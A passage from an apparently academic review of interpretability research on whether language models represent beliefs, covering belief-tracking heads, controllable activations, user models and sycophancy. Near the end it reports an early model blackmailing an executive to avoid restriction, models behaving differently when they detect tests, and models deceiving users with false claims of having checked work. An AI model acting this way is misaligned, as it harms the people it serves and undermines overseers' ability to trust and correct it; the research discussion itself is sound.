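| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

In the first row, a direction from photographs affected answers about Alice more than the direction from beliefs did. In other rows, directions from beliefs had about a third of the usual effect on code, and directions from code had less than a quarter of the usual effect on photographs. Each signal probably has a part shared across tasks and a part specific to its own task.

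The divergence signal also doesn't determine the answer by itself. In another experiment, Sahin and colleagues took the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories and added it to the residual stream in true-belief stories. The retrieval heads then attended more to the truck's old location than to its current one, but the model answered with the old location in only 31 per cent of the stories. When they subtracted the difference in false-belief stories, only 5 per cent of answers changed to the current location.

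The Python programs allowed two checks that the stories did not. One was for order of mention, since the outdated location always comes first in the stories. When Sahin and colleagues matched the answer's position in pairs of programs, the divergence heads had roughly the same effect as before.

They also looked at positions in a copied list where the copy and the original still agreed. The heads' outputs mostly reflected whether the list was a separate copy, not whether the value at that position differed from the original. If the heads treat beliefs in the same way, they mark Alice as having a separate record that is no longer updated as the world changes, rather than marking her belief about the truck as false. Most of that record may still be right.

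### Heads that seem specific to belief

A study from August 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that plans and runs its own interpretability experiments, and used it to study belief. The system tested small models with prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", followed by a question about either what James thinks or where the final really is. Unlike Steele and colleagues' texts, these prompts don't include the true answer, so the model has to know it from training.

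The system ranked attention heads by how much the model's answers depended on them, then masked the most important ones by setting their output to zero. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, which chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What the system masked | Correct about what James thinks | Correct about reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
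| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

Masking these heads had little effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text, and masking random heads made little difference to its answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for attributed beliefs and for what they call personal belief, although the questions used to test personal belief are about the facts.

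The last row has a simpler explanation. Los Angeles is the only city in the prompt. If masking the three heads made the model answer every question with it, the model would always be right about what James believes and usually wrong about reality. The three heads may therefore help the model use what it learned in training instead of copying from the prompt, and that role need not involve belief.

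The head in layer 4 is harder to explain this way. If it just copied Los Angeles into every answer, masking it should have made the model better at questions about reality, but the model got slightly worse at them. The head seems to matter mainly when the question is about James, but it might also matter for questions about what a film shows or a newspaper reports. Wang and colleagues excluded heads that were important for plain factual questions, but that doesn't test whether the head also matters when something other than a person is wrong.

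The corresponding heads in other models are also very early. In the two smallest Qwen models, they are in the first layer, where a head's only input is the words and their positions. Such a head could detect the word "thinks" or move "Los Angeles" to a place where later layers can use it, but it couldn't infer what anybody believes. And since every prompt states the belief, the study doesn't show whether these heads are needed when a model has to infer the belief.

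### How the findings fit together

Steele and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found parts of a model that affect answers about belief much more than answers about the facts, or the reverse. Sahin and colleagues did not identify any mechanism specific to belief, but their results, like those of Steele and colleagues, suggest that models choose which version to report separately from retrieving its content. In both studies, the component that makes the choice does not seem to contain the answer.

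The router and the divergence heads may be separate mechanisms, because they respond to different changes. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, the text stays the same and the wording of the question determines whether the model should report a belief or a fact. In Sahin and colleagues' experiments, every story ends with the same question about Alice, and the events determine whether her belief still matches the world. A model could need both. The router would select Alice's perspective, and the divergence heads would indicate whether that perspective calls for the old location or the new one. Both groups studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so researchers could test this by removing the belief router and checking whether the divergence heads still affect the answer.

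Wang and colleagues' belief heads are much earlier in the model than the divergence heads, and may help to move a stated belief towards the value slot. They seem specific to belief, but this doesn't contradict the other results, because Wang and colleagues compared beliefs only with facts. Steele and colleagues' first paper also found a clear separation between beliefs and facts. The evidence for shared machinery appeared only when researchers added paintings, photographs and code.

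### Can general parts make a concept of belief?

Shared parts help explain how a model could recombine what it represents. A model that can put any colour in a value slot and combine its routers can represent many combinations with a few parts.

But the same evidence weakens the claim that the recombining parts form a concept of belief. They may belong to a more general ability to keep several versions of the world apart. When a copied Python list `b` keeps its old contents after the original, `a`, changes, `b` isn't wrong about anything, because a copy isn't supposed to keep up with the original. Alice's belief is supposed to match the truck's location, and it doesn't. A signal that treats the two cases alike can't represent Alice's error, so if a model understands that beliefs can be mistaken, that understanding must come from something else in it.

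We can reply that this is true of any concept that has parts. The concept of a widow draws on the concepts of marriage and death, but it's still a concept of widows because of how it combines them. If Perner is right, people don't have a separate mechanism for belief either, so it would be unfair to require one in a language model.

This reply shows that shared parts don't rule out a concept of belief, but it doesn't show that a model has one. To have one, the model would have to connect the general parts in ways that suit beliefs and not photographs. Alice's belief, unlike a photograph, changes if someone phones to tell her about the truck, and it affects where she drives. In Sahin and colleagues' belief stories, the model is asked where Alice would go, so it must connect her outdated record to her behaviour somehow. But the stories are so simple that it could do this by treating "where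 would Alice go" as another way of asking what her record contains.

Sahin and colleagues say that their results don't rule out circuits specific to belief. They copied head outputs only at the last token, where the model is about to answer. Before that, the model has to work out from the story whether Alice's belief is out of date, and this is where beliefs differ most from photographs and lists. A model can tell that a copied list is out of date from `.copy()` and a later change, but for Alice it has to take into account where she was, what she could see and whether anybody told her. Any machinery specifically for belief is probably in these earlier steps, and the visibility lookback is the best candidate so far. No one has yet tested whether that lookback also works for a camera that is pointing the wrong way.

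## Does the state only follow the input, or can the model control it?

One objection is that nothing in a language model is stimulus-independent, because the model computes every activation from its input and its parameters. If it represents that Anna thinks the cup is blue, earlier words in the text caused it to. If so, no state of a language model could be a concept by Camp's standard, whatever experiments show.

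*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about consciousness. Loops between brain regions keep activity going even at rest. A transformer's computation runs from the first layer to the last and stops, so the model processes information only "in a reactive mode".

The objection rests on a misreading of Camp's condition, which requires a thought to be independent of the state of affairs it represents, but not of every cause. When a friend mentions their dentist and you remember your own appointment next week, the remark causes your thought, but the thought is about the appointment, which hasn't happened yet.

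This reply implies that a language model could have concepts, but it doesn't show that it does. Whether it does depends on whether the wording of the text alone activates a state, or whether the model can also control that state.

### Four kinds of control

To say that a model controls a state can mean at least four things.

| What controls the state | Example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
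| The parameters | The model's parameters determine which state the sentence about Anna produces. | Nothing, because this is true of every state of every network. |
| An instruction | Someone tells the model to keep Anna's belief in mind while it does something else. | The model can bring up or drop the state, but only because the text asks it to. |
| The needs of a task | The model has to predict what Anna will pick up, and nothing mentions her belief. | The model can bring up the state because it is useful. |
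| The model's own text | The model writes "Anna still thinks it's blue" and uses the note later. | The model can prompt itself, at least once it has written the note. |

Control by the needs of a task is closest to what Prinz and Camp mean, but most experiments have tested control by instruction. That is easier to study because researchers know which concept to look for and when.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

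The best-known experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from the Claude 3 generation to Claude Opus 4.1. One version of the prompt asked the model to write a particular sentence and nothing else, and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Another told the model not to think about the word.

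Lindsey then compared the activations at each word of the sentence with a direction for the concept of aquariums. Lindsey found this direction by recording the model's activations when it was about to talk about aquariums and subtracting its average activations for other topics.

When the prompt told the models to think about the word, all nine represented it more strongly than unrelated words, and more strongly than when the prompt told them not to think about it. Most still represented the word somewhat when told not to. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and was typically larger in the older, less capable models.

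The models differed in the last layers, which determine the next word. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still active in the final layer, as though the model were about to say "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the level of unrelated words by then, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may just be more certain of the next word, and its representation of that word may drown out everything else. If so, the fading might not require any special ability to keep a thought silent.

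When the prompt said "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", Opus 4.1 represented aquariums about as strongly as when it was told to think about them. A threat of punishment had the opposite effect.

The effect depends on the prompt giving the model itself a reason to think about the word, not just on the positive or negative tone of the phrase around it. Lindsey tested this with sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", and with a prompt that promised the model a reward if the *user* thought about aquariums. In these cases, the gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent.

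The mechanism may still be simple. Some attention heads may carry "aquariums" into the new sentence whatever the prompt says, and an instruction or incentive could then mark the word as more or less worth attending to. Lindsey suspects that models developed this ability for talking about a topic on request, and that thinking about one silently uses the same machinery.

### How precise is the control?

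In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the task with 25 open-weight models, 50 sentences and 10 concepts, such as bread. They measured the effect of an instruction as

$$d' = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{instruction}} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $\bar{r}$ is the average strength of the concept in the activations, with or without the instruction, and SD is how much the strength varies between sentences when there is no instruction.

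The instruction "Think about bread" raised the concept by 14 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.8 in GPT-OSS 20B. This measure uses the layer with the largest effect, so a small positive score could be due to chance.

The models could also adjust the strength. Kowalski and colleagues asked them to think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. In at least 11 of the 25 models, the rank correlation between requested and actual strength was 0.92 or higher. This is better evidence of control than the first result, because the four prompts mention bread equally often and differ only in a number.

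Models controlled the timing of a concept less precisely. They could concentrate it at the end of a sentence fairly well, but were worse at limiting it to the beginning or middle. None of them could concentrate it in a particular layer when instructed to. We shouldn't read much into this failure, since people can't direct a thought to a chosen group of neurons either.

More capable models were not better at controlling their states. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the best overall score, and within most families the newer models did worse. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may control their states in ways these measurements do not detect. In two families of Olmo models, control improved during training even though no stage was designed to improve it.

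Gemma 3 27B also kept some control over the state while doing another task. It was instructed to think about a concept while factorising polynomials. This did not make its answers worse, though its accuracy fell with difficulty, from 96 per cent on the easiest problems to 11 per cent on the hardest. The instructed concept stayed stronger than other concepts at most difficulty levels, but on the hardest problems the difference was no longer clearly above zero.

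### Is mentioning the word enough?

The baseline in Kowalski and colleagues' main comparison doesn't mention bread, so some of the increase under "think about bread" could come from the word "bread" rather than from the instruction. A follow-up to Lindsey's study suggests that this is a serious problem.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read Claude models' activations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much a small change in the residual stream at one token $t$ changes its final state at that token or a later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over many texts:

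$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Applying this average to an activation, and then applying the model's usual step for selecting a word, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the prompt, so the model was doing a calculation while copying an unrelated sentence, not just carrying a word forward from the instruction.

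But the model often did this without being told to. For both categories and sums, just mentioning the topic brought up the target on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the topic had roughly the same effect as mentioning it.

This resembles the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think about a white bear find it hard not to. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept the prompt told the model to suppress was harder to recover from the activations than one the prompt simply mentioned, but far easier than one that never came up.

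Kowalski and colleagues, by contrast, found that "do not think about bread" usually reduced the concept's measured strength to about its level for a prompt that didn't mention bread. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Kowalski and colleagues averaged over the whole sentence, while Gurnee and colleagues counted a target if it ranked first at any layer and any token, even briefly. In Gemma 3 27B, the later activations also still pointed somewhat towards the forbidden concept, but they were smaller overall, which reduced the measured strength.

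A different instruction gives clearer evidence of control. When the prompt said that the topic was irrelevant to the task, every Claude model tested represented the topic much more weakly than when the prompt just mentioned it. So these models can weaken a representation, but the wording of the instruction matters a great deal.

Another experiment limits what we can infer when a model strengthens a representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "Python" rose sharply in the lens. They also used a probe for the features of real Python code, with the part visible to the lens removed, and its reading hardly changed. The same happened with tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction seems to have strengthened the label without changing how the model represented the code.

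We could make the same mistake with Anna. If we ask a model to keep her belief in mind, "blue" might become active without any state that represents her as believing something. The lens can't show whether such a state exists, because it lists words without showing how they are connected. "Anna", "cup" and "blue" could be parts of the thought that Anna believes the cup is blue, or that Anna has a blue cup. The experiments with aquariums and bread avoid this problem because they only test whether a single topic is active.

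### When a task needs the representation

An instruction to think about something is also an unusual reason to think about it, and Gurnee and colleagues report several cases in which a task affects what a model represents without one.

When Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," the word "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The model used a word that had not yet appeared in the text to choose the words before it. But the input strongly suggested "fight", because it mentioned a soldier and called for a rhyme with "night".

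In another experiment, the input stayed the same and only the task changed. The model read a passage with line breaks at a regular width. To continue the passage with the right line breaks, the model has to track the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 places in the passage. They appeared at more places when it had to give only the first letter of the number.

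The researchers then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. The model therefore represents the length in a form it can use for different purposes only when a question requires it. This falls between control by instruction and control by need, because the question mentions the length but doesn't instruct the model to think about it.

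A third experiment resembles a test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. The model read a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the direction for France from some of the middle layers made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often. This hardly affected its ability to name France when that was the right answer. The model was using its representation of France to avoid saying "France", so the representation does more than make the model likelier to say the word.

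These tasks involve rhymes, numbers and countries. The closest evidence on beliefs comes from Ackerman's container game, in which most of the stronger models could name a teammate's false belief but, without written reasoning, often failed to act on it. Models seem to bring up the belief much more reliably when asked about it than when they need it to choose an action. GPT-5.2 was an exception, so this isn't a limit on language models in general, but nobody has looked at what happens inside GPT-5.2 during the game.

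### Control through the model's own text

The same models did much better when they could reason in writing, because they first wrote down who had seen what, which gave them the input they needed. Dehaene and colleagues consider this a partial answer to their own objection, since a model that reads what it has just written has a loop that a single pass through its layers lacks.

Gurnee and colleagues found that writing can partly replace internal states. They removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token while Sonnet 4.5 solved math word problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

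Whether this counts as endogenous control depends on what we count as the system. If the system is one pass through the layers, a note about Anna is an external input like any other. If it is the model plus the text it produces, the note is part of the model's thinking, much as inner speech is part of ours. The wider definition seems fairer, since the model wrote the note itself.

Written reasoning can keep a thought available and build on it, but it can't be the source of all of a model's control. Something must have led the model to write about Anna's belief at that point. If the user's question mentioned her belief, the note was only a response to the input. If the model wrote the note because its plan depended on what Anna would do, the task had already led the model to consider her belief before it began the note.

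### Holding a belief or looking it up again

Steele and colleagues found that models look up attributed values when a question calls for them. This might seem to rule out control, because if there is no active state for Anna's belief between the story and the question, the model has nothing to control during that time.

However, endogenous control includes both holding a representation and recalling it. A transformer has little need to hold one, because attention gives it access to the activations at every earlier token. Human working memory has no such complete record, but some neuroscientists think that we keep items in mind partly through temporary changes in the connections between neurons, without continuous activity, and reactivate them when we need them. A person who isn't thinking about Anna's mistake now, but will remember it before it matters, has control over the thought.

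So the answer depends on what sets off the lookup. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was always a question about the person or the object, as we would expect if the state only followed the input. Their results don't show whether anything else could set it off.

In the aquarium experiment, what appears to be one thought lasting a whole sentence may instead be a series of separate lookups, in which attention heads look back at the word "aquariums" at one token after another. In Lindsey's results, the concept was often strong at some tokens and weak at others, with no obvious pattern, which fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

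Delays could help distinguish the two. Following a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache, Lindsey tried sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a list beginning with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the strongest lens directions impaired the model's prediction when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. The model therefore seems to need states of this kind to predict the last word after a gap. These states might last throughout the gap, or appear only at the end, when the model looks back.

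### How to test control of an attributed belief

None of these experiments tests whether a model can control its representation of someone's belief. A test could combine the aquarium task with a later choice that depends on what Anna believes.

In the story, a red cup is in a closed cupboard. Ben tells Anna that it is blue and tells Carl that it is green, and both believe him. The cup was never blue or green, and the story mentions each colour once. Across many stories, researchers would vary the names, the colours and their order.

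Before the story, the model reads one of the instructions below. After the story, it copies an unrelated sentence while the researchers measure how strongly it represents each colour. In the last three conditions, it then has to put a sweet under a blue, green or red saucer.

| Instruction before the story | What it tests | Colour we would expect during the copying |
|---|---|---|
| While you copy, keep in mind what colour Anna thinks the cup is. | Control by instruction | Blue |
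| While you copy, keep in mind what colour Carl thinks the cup is. | Whether the model can choose between two people's beliefs | Green |
| Nobody has written down what colour Anna thinks the cup is. | The effect of a mention | Blue, but more weakly |
| Afterwards, put a sweet under the saucer that Anna will lift. She wants the one that matches the cup. | Control by the needs of a task | Blue |
| Afterwards, put a sweet under the saucer that Anna will lift. She wants the one nearest the door. | A mention of Anna when her belief doesn't matter | None in particular |
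| Afterwards, put a sweet under the saucer that a machine will lift. It scans the cup and lifts the one that matches. | The same choice without a belief | Red |

None of the instructions names a colour, so a strong representation of blue can't come directly from the instruction. If $s$ is the average strength of a colour over the copied words, we can measure how much blue stands out from the other two as

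$$B = s_{\text{blue}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{green}}).$$

The most important comparison is between $B$ when Anna wants the matching saucer and $B$ when she wants the nearest one. Both instructions mention Anna but not belief. If $B$ is higher in the first case, the model is retrieving her belief because the task requires it.

A higher $B$ would show only that blue is active. To test whether the model uses this state, researchers could run it on a second story, in which Ben tells Anna green and Carl blue, and insert the activations from the copied sentence in that run at the same place in the original run. They would also have to block attention from the tokens where the model chooses a saucer to the story and to everything between the story and the copied sentence. Otherwise the model could look up Anna's belief again instead of using the state it held while copying. If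 the model then chooses the green saucer, it was relying on that state.

The machine is a check on this step. If the story is hidden and the model can't choose the red saucer either, it isn't holding any colour in a usable form, so we can't conclude anything specific about belief.

A model could still pass by holding a single colour without connecting it to Anna. In a harder version, the model would learn only after the copying whether Anna or Carl will lift the saucer, so it would have to keep blue connected with Anna and green with Carl. Replacing the two people with two photographs of the cup would show whether this ability is specific to beliefs.

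Researchers should also vary the unrelated task. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), the kind of intervening text affected how strongly a forbidden concept returned. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could represent two topics at the same token, but rarely a topic and the result of a sum. A model might therefore keep representing an agent's belief while copying a sentence but not while doing arithmetic.

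The model should also do the task with the whole story visible. It might show no trace of blue during the copying and fail when the story is hidden, but still choose the blue saucer when it can look back. That would mean it can't hold Anna's belief in mind but can retrieve it for a choice that doesn't mention the belief.

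## Do models represent what their users and overseers believe?

A story's narrator describes what each character saw, heard or said, but no narrator describes a chatbot's user. If someone asks which antibiotic to take for the flu without saying they think antibiotics work against it, the model has to infer that belief from the question.

### Why predicting text might require a model of its author

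Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a reason to expect such inferences. What people write depends on what they believe and want. Suppose an author with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ and expresses it as the text $U$. The probability of a text is then

$$P(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} P(B,D)\,P(I \mid B,D)\,P(U \mid I).$$

The training data contain only the texts, but a model that can infer an author's beliefs from the start of a text will be better at predicting the rest. For example, to continue an article arguing that rutabagas are sentient, it helps to know what else its author is likely to believe. Andreas claims that models sometimes form rough, partial representations of what authors believe, want and intend, and that these affect what the models write next.

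Andreas illustrated this with a small network trained on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, including any contradictions. The articles didn't state their author's type, but a probe could identify it from the activations at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of the text it generated fitted that type.

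This supports the idea that learning to predict text can produce states that represent authors. But in this encyclopedia an author's type is just a set of beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether the network represents a kind of person or what that person believes. The articles also contain no independent facts, so the network had no way to learn that an author was wrong.

Anthropic similarly argued in 2026 that to continue a story, a model has to represent the minds of its characters and of its implied author. Training a model as a chatbot changes the task somewhat, because the model writes only the assistant's side of the conversation. It needs to represent whatever about the user helps it choose a reply, and a rough idea of the user's age or mood may often be enough.

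### Four things a model might represent about a user

Suppose a user writes, "I'm 70 and I've got the flu. Which antibiotic should I ask my doctor for?"

| What the model might represent | In this example |
|---|---|
| A trait of the user | The user is 70. |
| What the user said | They have the flu and want an antibiotic. |
| What the user believes | They think antibiotics work against the flu. |
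| That the user's belief is false | They think antibiotics work against the flu, but antibiotics have no effect on viruses. |

People can say things they don't believe. A doctor testing the chatbot, for example, might type the same message without believing that antibiotics help.

There is good evidence that models represent users' traits and stated opinions, but much weaker evidence that they represent beliefs users haven't stated, or that they mark a user's belief as false.

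### Traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display that showed a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and wealth during a conversation. They read the estimates with probes and could also change them. A follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions for such attributes in several open-weight chatbots.

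Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extended this to 13 attributes in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two copies of each model. One copy read a conversation, and the other saw only a multiple-choice question about the user. The researchers then trained two matrices, $A$ and $B$, to carry information about the user between the copies:

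$$v = A h_1, \qquad h_2' = h_2 + B v.$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of the two copies, and $v$ summarizes the user in 128 numbers. The second copy was meant to answer as if it had read the conversation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with these summaries changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary activations and 13 per cent for a random direction. It also changed answers about the other attributes 37 per cent of the time, so the attributes aren't fully separate in the model. The model uses at least some of this information, since it refused 62 per cent of a set of harmful requests when the researchers made the user's intentions seem benign instead of hostile, down from 98 per cent.

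The "belief" in the study's title is the model's belief about its user. The 13 attributes include how much the user trusts AI and what kind of evidence they prefer, but none covers what they think is true about antibiotics or any other subject.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, come closer in principle, because their definition of a user attribute includes whether the user knows a particular fact. They trained a decoder, itself a language model, to answer questions about the user from another model's activations. But on real conversations they could test it properly only on gender, where its answers matched the assumption implied by the other model's later replies 73 per cent of the time.

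### What the user said

Researchers have learned more about how models process users' opinions by studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used questions that three small models answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it to find where the opinion affected the answer.

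In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to influence the last token around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly lowered accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

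These "opinion heads" do more than copy words. When the user described the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming hydrogen, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight when the user gave the opinion in a later message, or when the question had no answer options. It fell to four when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered only in that case carried the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

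So different wordings of an opinion lead to much the same state, which is one of the tests for a concept. But in every case where these heads carried an answer, the user had stated or described it and presumably believed it. Researchers could separate what the user mentions from what the user believes by having the user write, "My teacher says it's hydrogen, but I think she's wrong." If the heads still carried hydrogen as the user's answer, they would be tracking mentions rather than beliefs.

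These heads also might not respond to a belief the user only implies. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages in which users stated their attributes or gave strong hints. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages but at most 0.43 on attributes that the model had inferred from natural conversations. If the same is true of beliefs, a state that appears when a user writes "I believe antibiotics work" might not appear when they only ask for antibiotics.

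### Does agreeing with users require representing their beliefs?

A model could agree with a user because it represents what they believe and want to hear, or because it treats their claim as evidence about the question. Sycophancy alone therefore doesn't show that models represent what users believe.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found support for this explanation in four leading models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers added a false claim to questions the models could answer, and varied who made the claim. The models changed their answers more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert.

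They also told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, although separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. A model trying to please the user should have agreed less when the user couldn't see its reply.

In open-weight models, removing a very small set of parameters that supported sycophancy also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Much of sycophancy may therefore involve no belief attribution. A model can go from "the user says it's B" to "it's probably B" without representing B as the user's belief or as a mistake, just as someone who hears Maxi say that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard can look there without considering what Maxi believes.

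### Representing that the user is wrong

To correct a misunderstanding deliberately, a model has to represent both what the user believes and that this belief is false. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to score several assumptions about a user from 0 to 1, including whether the user was right and whether the user had more information about the situation than the model. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the models' activations. Using the probes to steer towards "the user is right" made the models more sycophantic.

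However, a single score for being right doesn't identify a particular belief. The user with the flu is right about their age and probably about their illness, but wrong about the treatment. The score might instead reflect how reliable the user seems, which is a trait, or whether the claims in the message are true. Chen, Ying and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier work by Manav Pandey, who found attention heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. They argue that these heads probably track truth rather than anyone's opinion.

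Models can also miss users' unstated mistakes. Cheng and colleagues included questions that rest on false beliefs about cancer. In one, a woman whose husband had early-stage rectal cancer asked how soon after his colostomy they could travel. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave her the maximum score for being right, on the grounds that planning a trip after such an operation was reasonable.

### Keeping two speakers apart

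A model that represents a user's beliefs must also keep them separate from the assistant's own beliefs. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly separates the user's emotions from the assistant's.

The researchers used dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they looked for directions that represented the emotion in each speaker, both while that speaker was talking and while the other was.

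The direction for the assistant's fear during its own turn was very similar to the direction for the user's fear during the user's turn. But the directions for the current speaker's emotions were almost perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. The model therefore seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker, rather than one for users and one for itself. The same directions appeared when the speakers were called Person 1 and Person 2.

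The researchers found no sign that the model keeps a representation of a speaker's emotion continuously active. When a text described two people's emotions and later referred to one of them as "her", the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again. This resembles Steele and colleagues' finding that models look up what a character believes when a question requires it.

Representing an emotion is simpler than representing a belief, though. A model can represent that a user is afraid just by connecting her with an emotion, but to represent that she thinks the cup is blue, it has to connect her with a thought that could be false. The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include how the current speaker might react to them. Similarly, a state that appears to represent a user's mistake could mostly be preparation for correcting it.

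The arrangement would still be useful for beliefs, since a model could use the same ability for any speaker. Researchers could test this with dialogues in which two speakers disagree about a cup's colour.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the ability to reason about characters is connected with the ability to understand speakers. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models between scores on theory-of-mind tasks and scores on tasks about what a speaker means. Theory-of-mind scores predicted how well models understood speakers better than knowledge of grammar did. But the speakers in such tasks are usually characters too, so this doesn't show that models apply the ability to their own users.

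### Detecting a test or representing the tester

An overseer is someone who tests, monitors or corrects a model. A model can detect that it is being tested without representing anything about the tester's mind. If tests tend to contain invented companies and tidy moral dilemmas, a model could learn to behave differently whenever it encounters them, responding to a type of situation much as it might respond to a trait of a user.

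In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, an AI assistant called Alex learns that Kyle, an executive who is about to restrict it, is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing Alex, sometimes blackmailed Kyle. The finished version never did, because it was too aware of being tested.

This test has two kinds of overseer: Kyle, who is fictional, and the researchers. In one run, the early version wrote that it would email Kyle to make clear that it knew about the affair. This was a plan to change what Kyle believed, so in its written reasoning the model attributed some beliefs to him. The researchers' internal measurements concerned emotional states rather than beliefs. They found that strengthening a state for desperation made blackmail more common and strengthening one for calm made it rarer.

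The finished version's good behaviour is even weaker evidence of how it represented the researchers' beliefs, because it may just have learned to behave well when there were signs of a test.

Models also respond to who their overseers are. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models details about different users. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 became 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 became less confident in this way.

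These models might represent what Askell thinks of them, or they might only associate her name with discussions of AI safety. Their written reasoning rarely helps us decide which is true, because in the main experiments it mentioned the user's identity in 0.84 per cent of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5 per cent.

Neither study measured an internal state about what a tester believes. To look for one, researchers would need to change the tester's beliefs while keeping the test the same. For example, two people could give a model the same exam, one believing that the model has already seen the answers and the other believing that it hasn't. A state that represents the tester's belief should differ between the two cases, while a state that only detects tests should not. Copying the belief state from one case to the other should then change the model's prediction of what the tester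 will conclude from a perfect score.

### When does deception require belief attribution?

Some orchids look enough like female wasps to attract males, which carry the orchids' pollen. The orchid deceives the wasp without representing what the wasp believes. A language model could mislead people in a similar way. If the people who rated its answers in training preferred confident reports, it might learn to end reports with "I've checked every figure" whether or not it had. That habit could give a reader a false belief even if the model didn't represent what the reader believes.

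Choi and colleagues warn that a model could give wrong answers to users who are unlikely to check them. To do so, the model may only have to represent a trait of the user, such as being a beginner, rather than any particular thing the user believes.

*Language Models Model Us* argues that keeping up a deception requires a good model of the listener's beliefs, because a system that says something unbelievable loses the listener's trust. Suppose Ben is planning a surprise party for Anna and asks an AI assistant to help keep it secret. He has told Anna that he will be in Leeds on Friday. If Anna asks where he is, the assistant can repeat that story.

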